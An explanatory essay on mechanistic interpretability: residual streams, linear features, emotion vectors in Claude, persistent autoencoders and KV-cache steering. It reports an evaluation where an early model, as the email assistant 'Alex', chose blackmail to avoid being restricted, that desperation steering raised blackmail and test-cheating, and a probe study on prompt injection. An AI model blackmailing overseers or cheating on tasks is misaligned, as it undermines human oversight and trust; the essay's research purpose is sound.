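# How local internal representations in neural networks relate to system-wide behavioural dispositions

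## How a transformer computes, and what counts as a feature

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Researchers can study the model from outside by recording its answers to many prompts. They can also study it from inside, because they can inspect every number it computes on the way to an answer. This second approach is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes its goal as reverse-engineering what a network has learned into algorithms that a person can follow.

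People mostly want to know about a model's general tendencies, such as whether it flatters its users or refuses dangerous requests, including in situations that nobody has tried. An interpretability researcher, by contrast, measures a pattern of numbers at one layer of the network for one piece of text. The tendency and the pattern are easy to confuse because they often share a name. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, deception, refusal and truthfulness among the properties that researchers have located inside language models, and each word also names a behavioural tendency. Whether finding the pattern supports a conclusion about the tendency depends a good deal on where in the computation the pattern occurs and what later steps do with it.

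### One prompt through the network

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates how a transformer works using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays", after which a trained model should give "basketball" a high probability.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose here that each word is one token. The network then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. This first vector, the embedding, doesn't depend on context, so "Jordan" gets the same one whether the text is about the athlete or the country. The network also uses each token's position in the text, and many models add this information at this stage.

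The vectors then pass through a stack of identical-looking blocks, each with its own learned numbers. A block has two layers, an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of them adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update for one token as

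x_mid = x_old + Attention(x_old, earlier tokens)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running vector x is the token's *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that, because each layer adds its output to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Whatever an early layer contributes therefore remains there for every later layer, unless some layer cancels it by adding its negative. The paper reports hints that certain components do this.

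The MLP works on each token's vector alone. Only attention lets one token's vector affect another's. An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side, and each head multiplies the vectors by learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value* for every token. To update token i, the head compares i's query with the key of every token up to and including i, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

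weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) v_j

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and softmax converts arbitrary scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A final matrix maps the output back to the width of the residual stream. Because j never exceeds i, information flows only forwards through the text, so "Michael" can influence the vector at "Jordan" but not the other way round.

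In the example, a head at the position of "Jordan" copies in the information that the previous token was "Michael". MLP layers combine the two names into a representation of the person and add associations learned in training, including basketball. At the position of "plays", a head in a later block retrieves that information. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector at "plays" into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This account is much simplified, since real models run many such paths in parallel, but the order of the steps is right.

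The software then draws one token at random from the distribution. If it draws "basketball", it appends the word to the text and runs the network again to get the next token. Each drawn token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so the same prompt can lead to quite different continuations.

### Weights, activations and the KV cache

A transformer's *weights* are the adjustable numbers in the embedding table and in the matrices of each layer. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The network uses the weights to compute new vectors, called its *activations*, for every input. Beckmann and Butlin note that a text of eleven tokens takes eleven passes through the same weights, and that each pass produces its own activations at every layer.

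Later tokens cannot change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software keeps these activations in memory after the pass that produced them, in the *KV cache*, instead of recomputing them at each step. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on making this cache more efficient, separates two phases of a model's operation. During *prefill*, the network processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores keys and values at every layer. During *decode*, it generates one token per step, computes attention against the cache, and appends the new token's keys and values. The cache grows with the text, and so does the amount of data read from it. For Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, Beckmann and Butlin count 8 heads in each of 80 layers and 100 earlier positions when the model processes token 101. This makes 64,000 separate links, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers.

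The cached vectors hold far more than the words of the transcript, but they can be recomputed from the same tokens and weights. Each key and value is the product of a fixed matrix and the residual stream at that layer. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) formalises the consequence that the cache contains no information beyond what the residual stream already had.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) locate a model's representation of something in its weights, which dispose parts of the model to become active in response to certain inputs. Activations only make the representation evident on a given occasion. A recorded activation therefore shows one exercise of a capacity whose full range lies in the weights.

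### Features, neurons and directions

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the upcoming output, that the network represents internally. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found the standard example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz give three reasons for counting it as a feature for the bridge. It was sensitive, becoming active for many descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and for images of it. It was also specific, reaching its strongest values only when the bridge was present, which rules out that it stood for bridges or landmarks in general. Finally, it played a causal role, since changing it changed the output.

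Some features represent something other than the subject of a text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) distinguishes a feature X, which represents some property of the current token, from "prev(X)", which represents the same property of the previous token, and "say(X)", which pushes the model to produce an output with that property. So a representation of rudeness could mean that the user has been rude or that the model is about to be, and a label such as "rudeness feature" does not distinguish the two.

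A *neuron* is one of the numbers inside an MLP layer, taken after the layer has applied its non-linear function. Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would correspond to one feature. Some neurons come close, but most are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by spreading each feature over many numbers.

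That is possible because a feature can correspond to a *direction* in the space of activations rather than to a single coordinate. If u is a vector of length one in the feature's direction, the feature's strength in an activation x is the projection x · u, which is how far x lies along that direction. A space with N dimensions has room for only N directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives that, if few features are active at a time, the number that one layer can hold and later layers can still easily access grows exponentially with the layer's number of neurons. Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, activating one feature also registers faintly as activity in others, which is called interference.

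The strength means different things for different features. For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, a larger value may indicate more of it. For an entity such as the bridge, Beckmann and Queloz suggest reading the value as how strongly the input points to that entity or how salient it makes the entity for the next prediction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that features are directions goes back at least to word vectors of the early 2010s, where subtracting the vector for "Spain" from that for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gave something close to "Paris". In its current form it is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), in a note by Chris Olah, concede that the company's earlier wording had mixed up two ideas, features as one-dimensional objects and features that behave linearly, and settle on the latter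 as the one that matters. The hypothesis then has two parts:

- *Composition as addition.* The network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. An activation is approximately s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + s₃u₃ and so on, with one term for each feature present.
- *Intensity as scaling.* How intense a feature is, or how confident the model is that it is present, corresponds to the size of its coefficient s. A text that is probably but not clearly about Monday gives a shorter vector along the Monday direction than an unambiguous one.

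If both hold, a researcher can measure one feature without accounting for the others, and can expect that adding a vector will strengthen one property in proportion to the amount added.

The linear representation hypothesis is contested. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as circular representations of the days of the week, and the weak version is so loose that almost no result could refute it. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) rejects both parts of the hypothesis as a basis for safety work, after Hewitt made a single direction produce four distinct behaviours by scaling its vector to four different lengths. Hewitt does not deny that linear methods often work.

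Lee and colleagues suggest that a claim of linearity should specify the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the data, which seems sensible. Changing the definition alone can change the result. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, and tried to read the state of the board from its activations with a linear classifier. When they labelled the stones black and white, accuracy was between 62 and 75 per cent. When they labelled them "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, it reached 99 per cent in a middle layer. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whose stones they were rather than by their colour, which a human observer would have thought of first.

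### Finding a direction

The simplest way to obtain a direction is the *difference of means*. One collects prompts that have some property and prompts that lack it, records the activation for each at the same layer and token position, and subtracts the second average from the first. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, give the usual form for N pairs of prompts p⁺ and p⁻, where f(p) is the activation for prompt p:

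s = (1/N) Σ [f(p⁺) − f(p⁻)]

Take an invented network whose activations have only two numbers, and six requests, three polite and three rude.

| Request | Activation | Strength along u |
|---|---|---|
| polite | (1, 7) | 6.2 |
| polite | (7, 3) | 6.6 |
| polite | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| rude | (−2, 3) | 1.2 |
| rude | (4, −1) | 1.6 |
| rude | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

The polite average is (4, 5) and the rude average is (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). Neither coordinate alone separates the groups, because the first is 1 for one polite request and 4 for a rude one, and the second is 3 for one request in each group. The groups lie far apart along u. A new request with activation (3, 3) has strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2, just on the polite side of the midpoint at 3.9.

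Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to single prompts, but it keeps any consistent difference between the polite and rude requests. If the polite requests had all been longer, u would have been partly a direction for length, and the calculation would not have shown this.

Difference of means requires that someone choose the property beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without labels. Researchers record a layer's activations on a large body of text and train a second, small network to reproduce each activation z by way of a hidden layer much wider than z itself. Training minimises

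‖z − SAE(z)‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁

where h(z) is the list of hidden values. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, with a weight α, penalises hidden activity, so that only a few hidden units are active for any one input. Each unit comes with a direction in the original space, and researchers then try to name it from the texts that activate it most. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came out of an SAE. The method has known faults: it can split one feature into several or merge parts of different ones, and its reconstructions are imperfect. It is also incomplete. Anthropic trained one that found 13 million features, with units for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model could answer questions about individual street corners, from which Olah inferred that at least a hundred times as many remained unfound.

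Researchers use three methods to study a direction. *Probing* trains a simple classifier to predict a property from activations, which tests whether the activations contain information about that property. *Ablation* removes a component or a direction from the computation to see what depends on it. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. In the invented network, adding 5u would move the average rude request exactly onto the average polite one.

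Each of these operations takes place at particular layers and tokens in a particular run, so the strength of 4.2 applies to only one request. A behavioural disposition is how probable a kind of response is across a stated range of situations, including situations that have not occurred. Even a single prompt has many possible continuations, because the model's output is sampled. What would have to be true of the network for a feature measured at one place in one run to be evidence of a disposition, which covers all the runs the model would produce?

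## What makes a representation local

Whether a feature measured in one place can be evidence of a disposition depends partly on how local it is, and "local" has several meanings in interpretability. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, apply the word to directions for emotions that they found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They report that the value of the fear direction at a given token reflects whatever fear matters to the text at that point, and does not record a mood that the assistant has been in since the conversation began. If they are right, one reading of the direction is mainly information about a passage. But a feature can also be local because it appears at only a few tokens, because only one part of the network contains it, or because little depends on it. That makes four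 senses:

- *Local in position.* The representation is active at only some tokens of the text.
- *Local in depth.* It appears in only some layers, or in a single component such as one attention head.
- *Local in content.* It represents what matters at the present point of the text, such as the mood of the current sentence, and not a lasting condition of the speaker.
- *Local in effect.* Changing it changes only a few kinds of output.

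The number of tokens at which a representation is active doesn't determine how long the thing it represents lasts. In the sentence "She had resented her brother for thirty years," a network might represent the resentment only at the last token, though the resentment itself is a lasting condition. A direction for gloom might be active at every token of a funeral scene and represent nothing beyond that scene. The number of tokens also doesn't determine how much a representation affects the output. A network could represent at every token of an essay that the author uses British spelling, and this would alter only a few words, such as "colour". Yet a value at the single token before a reply can influence every word of the reply, because the network can use the keys and values stored there when it processes each later token.

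The emotion directions seem to be local in content, but they are not local in depth or effect. The researchers measured how similar every emotion's vector was to every other's at each of 14 layers from the central part of the network, and the pattern of similarities was much the same from the early-middle layers to the late ones. Steering with a single vector, the one for desperation, raised the rates of both blackmail and cheating on programming tasks. This second result concerns breadth, the share of different kinds of situation or behaviour in which an intervention changes what the model does, which cannot be measured by recording activations alone.

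### Extracting the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 one-paragraph stories, twelve on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. Claude was told not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers then ran the stories through the model, recorded the residual stream at each layer, and averaged it over all tokens from the fiftieth onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

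What follows is the difference of means again, with 171 groups instead of two. If m_e is the average activation over the stories for emotion e, the first version of that emotion's vector is

v_e = m_e − (average of m over all emotions)

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. Some vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. They found the directions p₁, p₂ and so on along which those activations vary most, enough of them to account for half of the variance, and removed the part of each vector that lies along them:

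v_e′ = v_e − Σ_k (v_e · p_k) p_k

Their main findings also held without this second step. The procedure gives one vector for each emotion at each layer. Most of the published values come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

Averaging over nearly a whole story should favour anything that stays constant throughout it, so the method was, if anything, biased towards finding a lasting signal. Even so, when measured token by token across the same stories, each vector was most active on the parts that expressed or implied the emotion.

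It is less clear whether the vectors represent emotions or the vocabulary that goes with them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the extraction procedure with static word vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, averaged over each text. These averages reproduce three of the findings: the emotion of a story can be decoded, the decoding carries over to new topics, and it works even when the stories are not allowed to name the emotion. Because Anthropic has not released its stories, the replication tests the procedure, not Claude's activations on the same texts. But it shows that decoding emotions from stories is weak evidence that the vectors represent more than vocabulary. It does not address the steering results or the results from prompts in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly constant.

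One such prompt is "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". The researchers varied X and measured the vectors immediately before the model's reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that "afraid" rose and "calm" fell as the dose approached life-threatening amounts. An average of word vectors would barely change if only the number changed. Controlled prompts like this are the best evidence for what the vectors represent, and several also show how local the vectors are.

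### The user's turn and the assistant's turn

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with a label such as "Human:" or "Assistant:" before each turn. An active "happy" vector could represent emotion in the user's message or in the coming reply. To separate the two, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. In one, the user has lost a job after fifteen years. In another, the user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and in a third, the user complains that Claude's last response was a waste of time.

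The researchers measured the vectors' values at the full stop near the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.11, so the emotional profile at the full stop was largely unrelated to the one a few tokens later. "Loving" rose at the colon for all eight prompts, including the complaint.

They next let the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the vectors over those tokens. The values at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with these averages, compared with 0.59 for the values at the user's last punctuation mark. The colon values therefore account for about three-quarters of the variance, and the punctuation values for about one-third. This suggests that the activation at the colon reflects an emotional tone the model has prepared before it starts writing.

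This experiment is small, covering eight prompts and the opening words of each reply. It also uses the same vectors to predict the reply's emotion and to measure it. An independent rating of the text would have been a stronger test, although the printed replies match the readings in tone. For example, the reply to the cryptocurrency investor begins by expressing concern.

In a longer text, one vector can represent the emotions of several people in turn. The researchers traced the "desperate" vector through a test in which an early version of the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the inbox that an executive who is about to restrict it is having an affair. The vector's activation was low during the first, routine emails. It rose steeply on a message in which the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair secret, and it was high again while Alex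 reasoned that it had seven minutes left and decided on blackmail. It fell once Alex turned to ordinary correspondence. Averaging the activation over the whole transcript would have combined the executive's desperation with the assistant's.

### What changes between early and late layers

The vectors for one emotion respond to different things at different layers, so a description of a local representation needs to specify the layer as well as the token position. In one pair of prompts, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, and the rest of the message, about a big anniversary party, is identical. In early layers, the "happy" values differed most at the word "hard" or "good" and hardly at all in the shared text that followed. In late layers, a difference remained throughout the shared text. It peaked at "throwing", in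 "throwing a big anniversary party", continued at a low level, and became large again at the colon before the reply.

In late layers the vectors are not strictly local in position, because the value at a word about the party depends on a word from the previous sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues still regard the content as local, because the state of the marriage affects what the party means and how a reply should sound. Taken alone, though, the result would also fit a faint record of the speaker's mood that persists from word to word.

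A second Tylenol prompt makes that reading less plausible. The user feels great, is free of pain, has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference at the one digit that differs between the two versions. The model could hardly have detected an overdose there, since the word "Tylenol" comes later and information flows only forwards. Late layers combined the dose with its context, and the "terrified" vector became more active for 8,000 milligrams, with the sharpest difference at the colon. Some of the increase occurred on the user's own tokens. Because this user is cheerful, the vector cannot be tracking the speaker's mood at those tokens. Its activity fits better with an assessment of how dangerous the situation is.

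Negation shows the same progression. At an emotion word, early layers gave similar values whether or not the user was feeling the emotion. By the late layers, the value for "not feeling" had dropped nearly to zero. The researchers conclude that early layers encode the emotional connotation of words, while later ones encode the emotion relevant to the next few tokens. They call early-middle-layer representations "sensory" and middle-late-layer ones "action", which resembles the distinction between a feature X and "say(X)". But they found that both kinds were local in content, since each concerned the current or upcoming phrase.

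The last of these experiments limits how much one can infer from this, because it shows that a system can keep track of a lasting condition even when one of its representations comes and goes. The researchers wrote 16 short texts of the form "Person A is [one emotion] but Person B is [another]", each followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. When the text referred back to a calm friend as "her", for example, the "calm" vector was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had therefore kept the information about who felt what, and it retrieved the right emotion when the person became relevant again.

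### Present speaker and other speaker

If emotions stay attached to people in this way, there might be vectors specific to the assistant's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for them in dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each randomly assigned an emotion. They extracted four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from.

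The vectors for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turns were very similar to those for the human's emotion on the human's turns. The two sets for the emotion of whoever was not speaking were also very similar to each other, and were nearly at right angles to the first two sets. The model thus has one set of directions for the *present speaker* and another for the *other speaker*, and it uses both no matter who is speaking. Replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names produced nearly the same vectors. The original story vectors were closer to the present-speaker set.

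The other-speaker vectors also seem to encode part of the present speaker's reaction to the other speaker's emotion. The vector for "the other speaker is angry" was most similar to the present-speaker vectors for sorry, guilty and docile. The researchers note that some of these similarities may come from how Claude, which wrote the dialogues, models people's responses to each other.

The lack of an assistant-specific set makes it harder to read the assistant's character from these vectors. In Anthropic's example, when Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's at the end. The direction is the same in both cases, so a researcher cannot tell from its value alone whose anger it represents. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which discusses language models in terms of Aristotle's notion of a disposition, therefore treats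 the study as evidence about emotion concepts and not about complete artificial emotions. That seems right for the vectors described so far, but the model may also have a more durable representation of what a speaker feels, which a method based on emotional stories might have missed.

### The search for a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues looked directly for what they called a *chronically* represented emotional state, one that a probe could detect on every token of a conversation, whether or not the emotion was relevant at that moment. For example, a person who has had terrible news stays sad while discussing the weather, and the probe would still detect that sadness.

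They worked with 15 emotions and five kinds of text. Each text began with a preamble that described a character's situation and emotion. The kinds differed in how the character's subsequent words related to that emotion. The researchers pooled the activations from the character's turns and trained one classifier on all of them, a *logistic regression*. For an activation x, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x for each emotion and converts the 15 sums into probabilities:

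P(emotion e | x) = softmax over e of (w_e · x + b_e)

Training sets the weights w_e and the offsets b_e. Because each score is a weighted sum, the classifier can find only information that the model represents linearly. The researchers held out a tenth of the data for testing. Guessing at random would give an accuracy of 1/15, or 0.067.

| Kind of text | What the character does after the preamble | Accuracy |
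|---|---|---|
| Naturally expressed | Speaks in keeping with the emotion | 0.713 |
| Hidden | Displays a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | Chats about something unrelated and unemotional | 0.386 |
| Unexpressed, story writing | Writes a story whose characters feel something else | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, discussing others | Talks about another person's emotion | 0.826 |

The probe identified the emotion far more often than chance in every condition, and it did best where the character was talking about somebody else. Some of this accuracy may come from how the researchers produced the texts. In four of the five conditions, a language model wrote the character's words from a prompt that named the emotion, and it may have left traces in the wording despite instructions to conceal it. In the neutral-topic condition, the researchers instead attached new preambles to ready-made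 dialogues, whose wording could contain no such traces. Accuracy was lowest in that condition, but at 0.386 it was still nearly six times chance, so some information from the preamble did reach the later tokens.

The researchers then applied the probe to a large collection of natural documents and examined the passages where it was most active. These passages had little recognisable emotional content, and the probe's values were very low throughout. In the same kind of test, each story vector had been most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The researchers concluded that the new probe had probably fitted peculiarities of the training texts instead of learning a general representation of an inner emotion.

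A related attempt to find a representation of what a character really feels failed in a more informative way. The researchers used dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another, with 100 dialogues for each of the 210 ordered pairs of 15 emotions. In one, Cameron, passed over for promotion and privately desperate about medical bills, calmly tells a colleague that the successful candidate will do well. From the character's turns, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector for each hidden emotion. In natural text, the vector for hidden anger was most active where people say things like "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in circumstances that would make most people angry. Steering with it made characters deny or evade the emotion. The researchers therefore renamed these *emotion deflection* vectors, because they represent an emotion that the context implies and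 the speaker is declining to express. These vectors too represent something happening at a particular point in the text, although every label in the training data referred to an inner state.

These failures count against one specific picture of a lasting mood, in which each emotion has a direction that stays active on all of a speaker's tokens, works the same way whether the speaker expresses, hides or ignores the emotion, and is noticeable in ordinary text. Linear methods easily found the present-speaker vectors, so they would probably have found such a direction too if it were at all strong.

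The evidence against a weaker or more specialised signal is thinner. The test on natural documents was harder on this probe than on the story vectors, because a probe for unexpressed emotion *should* be active on passages where no emotion is visible. A reader who does not know what happened to the speaker earlier cannot tell a correct detection from noise by looking at the passage. The very low values are stronger evidence, since they do not depend on anyone's reading of the passages.

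Sofroniew and colleagues leave two possibilities open. The model might represent a lasting emotion nonlinearly, in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Or the emotion might be implicit in the keys and values of the context, from which attention can retrieve it when needed. The KV cache contains no information beyond what was in the residual stream, but the probe read only the character's own turns, while the cache also covers the preamble, where the text describes the emotion. If the emotion is stored this way, no representation of Cameron's desperation needs to be active while he talks about his colleague, provided that the model can retrieve it once somebody asks how he is.

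The search also covered only invented characters in short texts, with an emotion stated in the preamble. It did not follow the assistant through a long conversation in which an emotion might build up from events. The researchers say that they cannot rule out representations specific to the assistant, and that their reliance on synthetic stories may have shaped their findings. All of the experiments concern one model, and outside researchers cannot repeat the measurements on it because Anthropic has not released its weights.

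An assistant could seem to have a steady mood even if no emotional activation lasts from one token to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model might activate similar emotion concepts anew at each token, perhaps by attending to the same earlier passages each time. An assistant that sounded gloomy for an hour would then have activated those concepts thousands of separate times.

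## What a persistent global state would be, and where a transformer could keep one

An assistant might instead sound gloomy for an hour because a value inside the network changed early in the conversation and stayed changed. The search for a chronic emotional state in Claude found no such value, but it covered only emotions. Whether a transformer can keep a lasting state depends on what counts as one and where in the computation it could be.

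Suppose a model hosts a quiz and some activation represents the score, currently 3. The activation has *persistence* if it still represents 3 forty tokens later, during a question about rivers. It has *availability* if many different computations can use it, for instance to announce the score, end the quiz at the right moment or work out how far behind the other player is. The network is *updating* it if, after a correct answer, later computation produces a 4 from the 3 and uses the 4 from then on. A persistent state requires persistence and updating, and it is global if it also has availability.

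A value can have any of these properties without the others. The network might store the name of the quiz at the top of the text and never use it again, so the value would only be persistent. A model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" needs the concept of a spider for only a fraction of one pass, so that concept could be widely available and gone by the next token. A count of open brackets in a computer program lasts and changes with every bracket, but it may affect only where the brackets close.

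In a *recurrent network*, the usual design for language before transformers, a persistent state is part of the architecture. The network carries one vector h from token to token and computes its new value from the old value and the new token x:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

A recurrent network has to keep everything it retains from the text in its hidden state vector h, which it reads and rewrites at every step. A transformer has no such vector. It attends to the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which it never overwrites. It can revise something only by storing a newer version at a later token and attending to that instead.

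A network can revise a value this way only a limited number of times. A block's attention layer can use only what earlier blocks have produced, so if block 10 computes a value at token 50, block 11 is the first that can use it at token 51. If each token reads the previous token's value and stores a revised one, each revision must happen at least one block later than the last. A network with 28 blocks could therefore revise the value about 28 times, unless it combined several revisions in one block. Generated text avoids this limit because each new token enters the next pass at the first block, so every block can use it.

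The network's weights last longer than anything else in it, but they are the same in every conversation, so they cannot record what has happened in a particular one. The remaining places to keep a persistent state are the KV cache, the text, and features that stay active from token to token.

### Features that change slowly

A standard sparse autoencoder encodes each token separately, so it cannot represent how long a feature lasts. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) first tested whether features persist across tokens in two small open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They measured how much further the activation lay along a feature's direction when the feature was active than it did on average over all tokens, and then what share of this excess remained some number of tokens later. The share fell at very different rates for different features,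 and it fell more slowly in ordinary documents than in texts they had assembled from sentences of unrelated documents.

Activations therefore show some persistence that depends on the whole document. But a network that detected the subject anew in every sentence would produce the same result, because a document about chemistry keeps mentioning chemicals. The comparison with assembled texts cannot rule this out, because those texts also lack a constant subject.

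Luo and colleagues then built a new kind of autoencoder that learns how long each feature should last. It computes an activation a for every feature at the current token, as a standard one does, and adds it to a running value h:

h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

Each feature has its own coefficient λ, between 0 and 0.999. If λ is 0.5, a thousandth of the old value is left after ten tokens without new activation. If λ is 0.99, 90 per cent is left after ten tokens and 37 per cent after a hundred. The autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations from the running values, so training raises a feature's λ when retaining its old value improves later reconstructions. Researchers therefore don't have to choose the slow features in advance.

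Most of the 16,384 features were fast, and a small group were slow. The fast features were disproportionately active at nouns, and the slow ones at punctuation and conjunctions. To find out what the slow features represented, the researchers spliced together passages on different academic subjects, so that the subject changed at known points, and trained a linear probe to identify the current subject from a limited number of features. The probe did nearly as well with the slowest features as with features chosen using the subject labels. In a plot of exam questions from five subjects, the slow features also separated the subjects more clearly than the model's raw activations did.

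The running value h, however, is in the autoencoder, a separate measuring tool, and the language model does not compute h or have access to it. This matters most for the study's practical test, on *prompt injection*, where somebody hides a malicious instruction in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The researchers ran transcripts of such episodes through Gemma-2-2B, trained a probe at the end of the suspicious passage and applied it up to 350 tokens later. The performance of probes on fast features and on standard autoencoders fell towards chance with distance, while a probe on the slow features kept a clearer signal. But a feature with λ at its maximum of 0.999 would keep 70 per cent of its value over 350 tokens even if the language model had lost all trace of the injection. Luo and colleagues suspect that the signal comes partly from values carried over in this way and partly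 from the same features becoming active again.

The researchers also steered Gemma along the slow features' directions while it answered whether an injection had occurred. This shifted the answer more consistently than steering along directions from standard autoencoders, so the directions do affect the answer. But the researchers added them at the last token of the question, where they could have this effect even if nothing had persisted until then. The researchers did not test whether slow features affect the agent that read the malicious text. The study gives reasonable evidence that some features persist, but no evidence that the network updates them.

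### The KV cache

Persistence is easier to establish for the KV cache, because a stored key or value stays exactly as it is for as long as the software keeps it. Belitsky and colleagues used this to influence a whole reply with a single edit. They collected prompts whose examples included worked reasoning and matching prompts whose examples gave only answers, and computed difference-of-means vectors S for the keys and the values at the last token. When a model had processed a new prompt, they added these vectors once, at one token position, in every layer:

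K* = K + c_k S_k

V* = V + c_v S_v

The coefficients c_k and c_v set the strength of the edit. Generation then ran as usual. The edit was stored at one position and affected later tokens when they attended to that position, whereas ordinary steering usually adds its vector again at every new token.

The edit was meant to make small models reason step by step, and its effect on accuracy was modest. The researchers tested six models on four sets of questions. When the models always chose the most likely next token, the edit raised accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. For example, Llama-3.2-3B went from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent on one set of science questions. When the models sampled their tokens, the edit helped in only 14 combinations, and it improved school mathematics in only one of the six models.

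The experiment shows that a transformer can retain something more clearly than its benchmark results suggest. The network could recompute everything in an unedited cache from the text. The added vectors correspond to no words in the prompt, so when the model's later reasoning changes, the cause must be the stored edit. The edit persists and is available to every later token, but the network doesn't update it, since the edited key and value stay the same throughout the reply.

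### The text as memory

In the conceptual paper *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's text is the only carrier of state from one generation step to the next. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The KV cache also survives from step to step, but they do not count it as a separate carrier because the model could rebuild it from the same tokens.

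In principle, the text can have all three properties. It lasts, any later computation can attend to it, and a model can update a written value by writing a newer one. But a reader cannot assume that the model uses the words with their English meanings. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the series 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. A variant could add ten to each number before writing it down and subtract ten when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but anyone who took the record at face value would be wrong about every number. The example shows only that such a mismatch is possible.

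A single word can have a lasting effect on a model's behaviour, even when it has no obvious bearing on that behaviour. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three DeepSeek-R1 *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and it ran much longer after "Okay" or "Alright". This might happen only because a different opening word leads to a different second word, then a different first sentence, and so on. To test this, the researchers took existing chains of reasoning, changed only the first word, kept the next 199 tokens and let the models continue.

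The change still had a large effect. On school mathematics problems, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419, while its accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 86.3 per cent. Replacing "To" or "First" with "Okay" raised the remainder from 48 tokens to 510. The size of the effect varied widely. For a larger model, the same substitution raised the remainder only from 43 tokens to 75, and on programming problems a short opening word cut the remaining reasoning by between 5 and 13 per cent.

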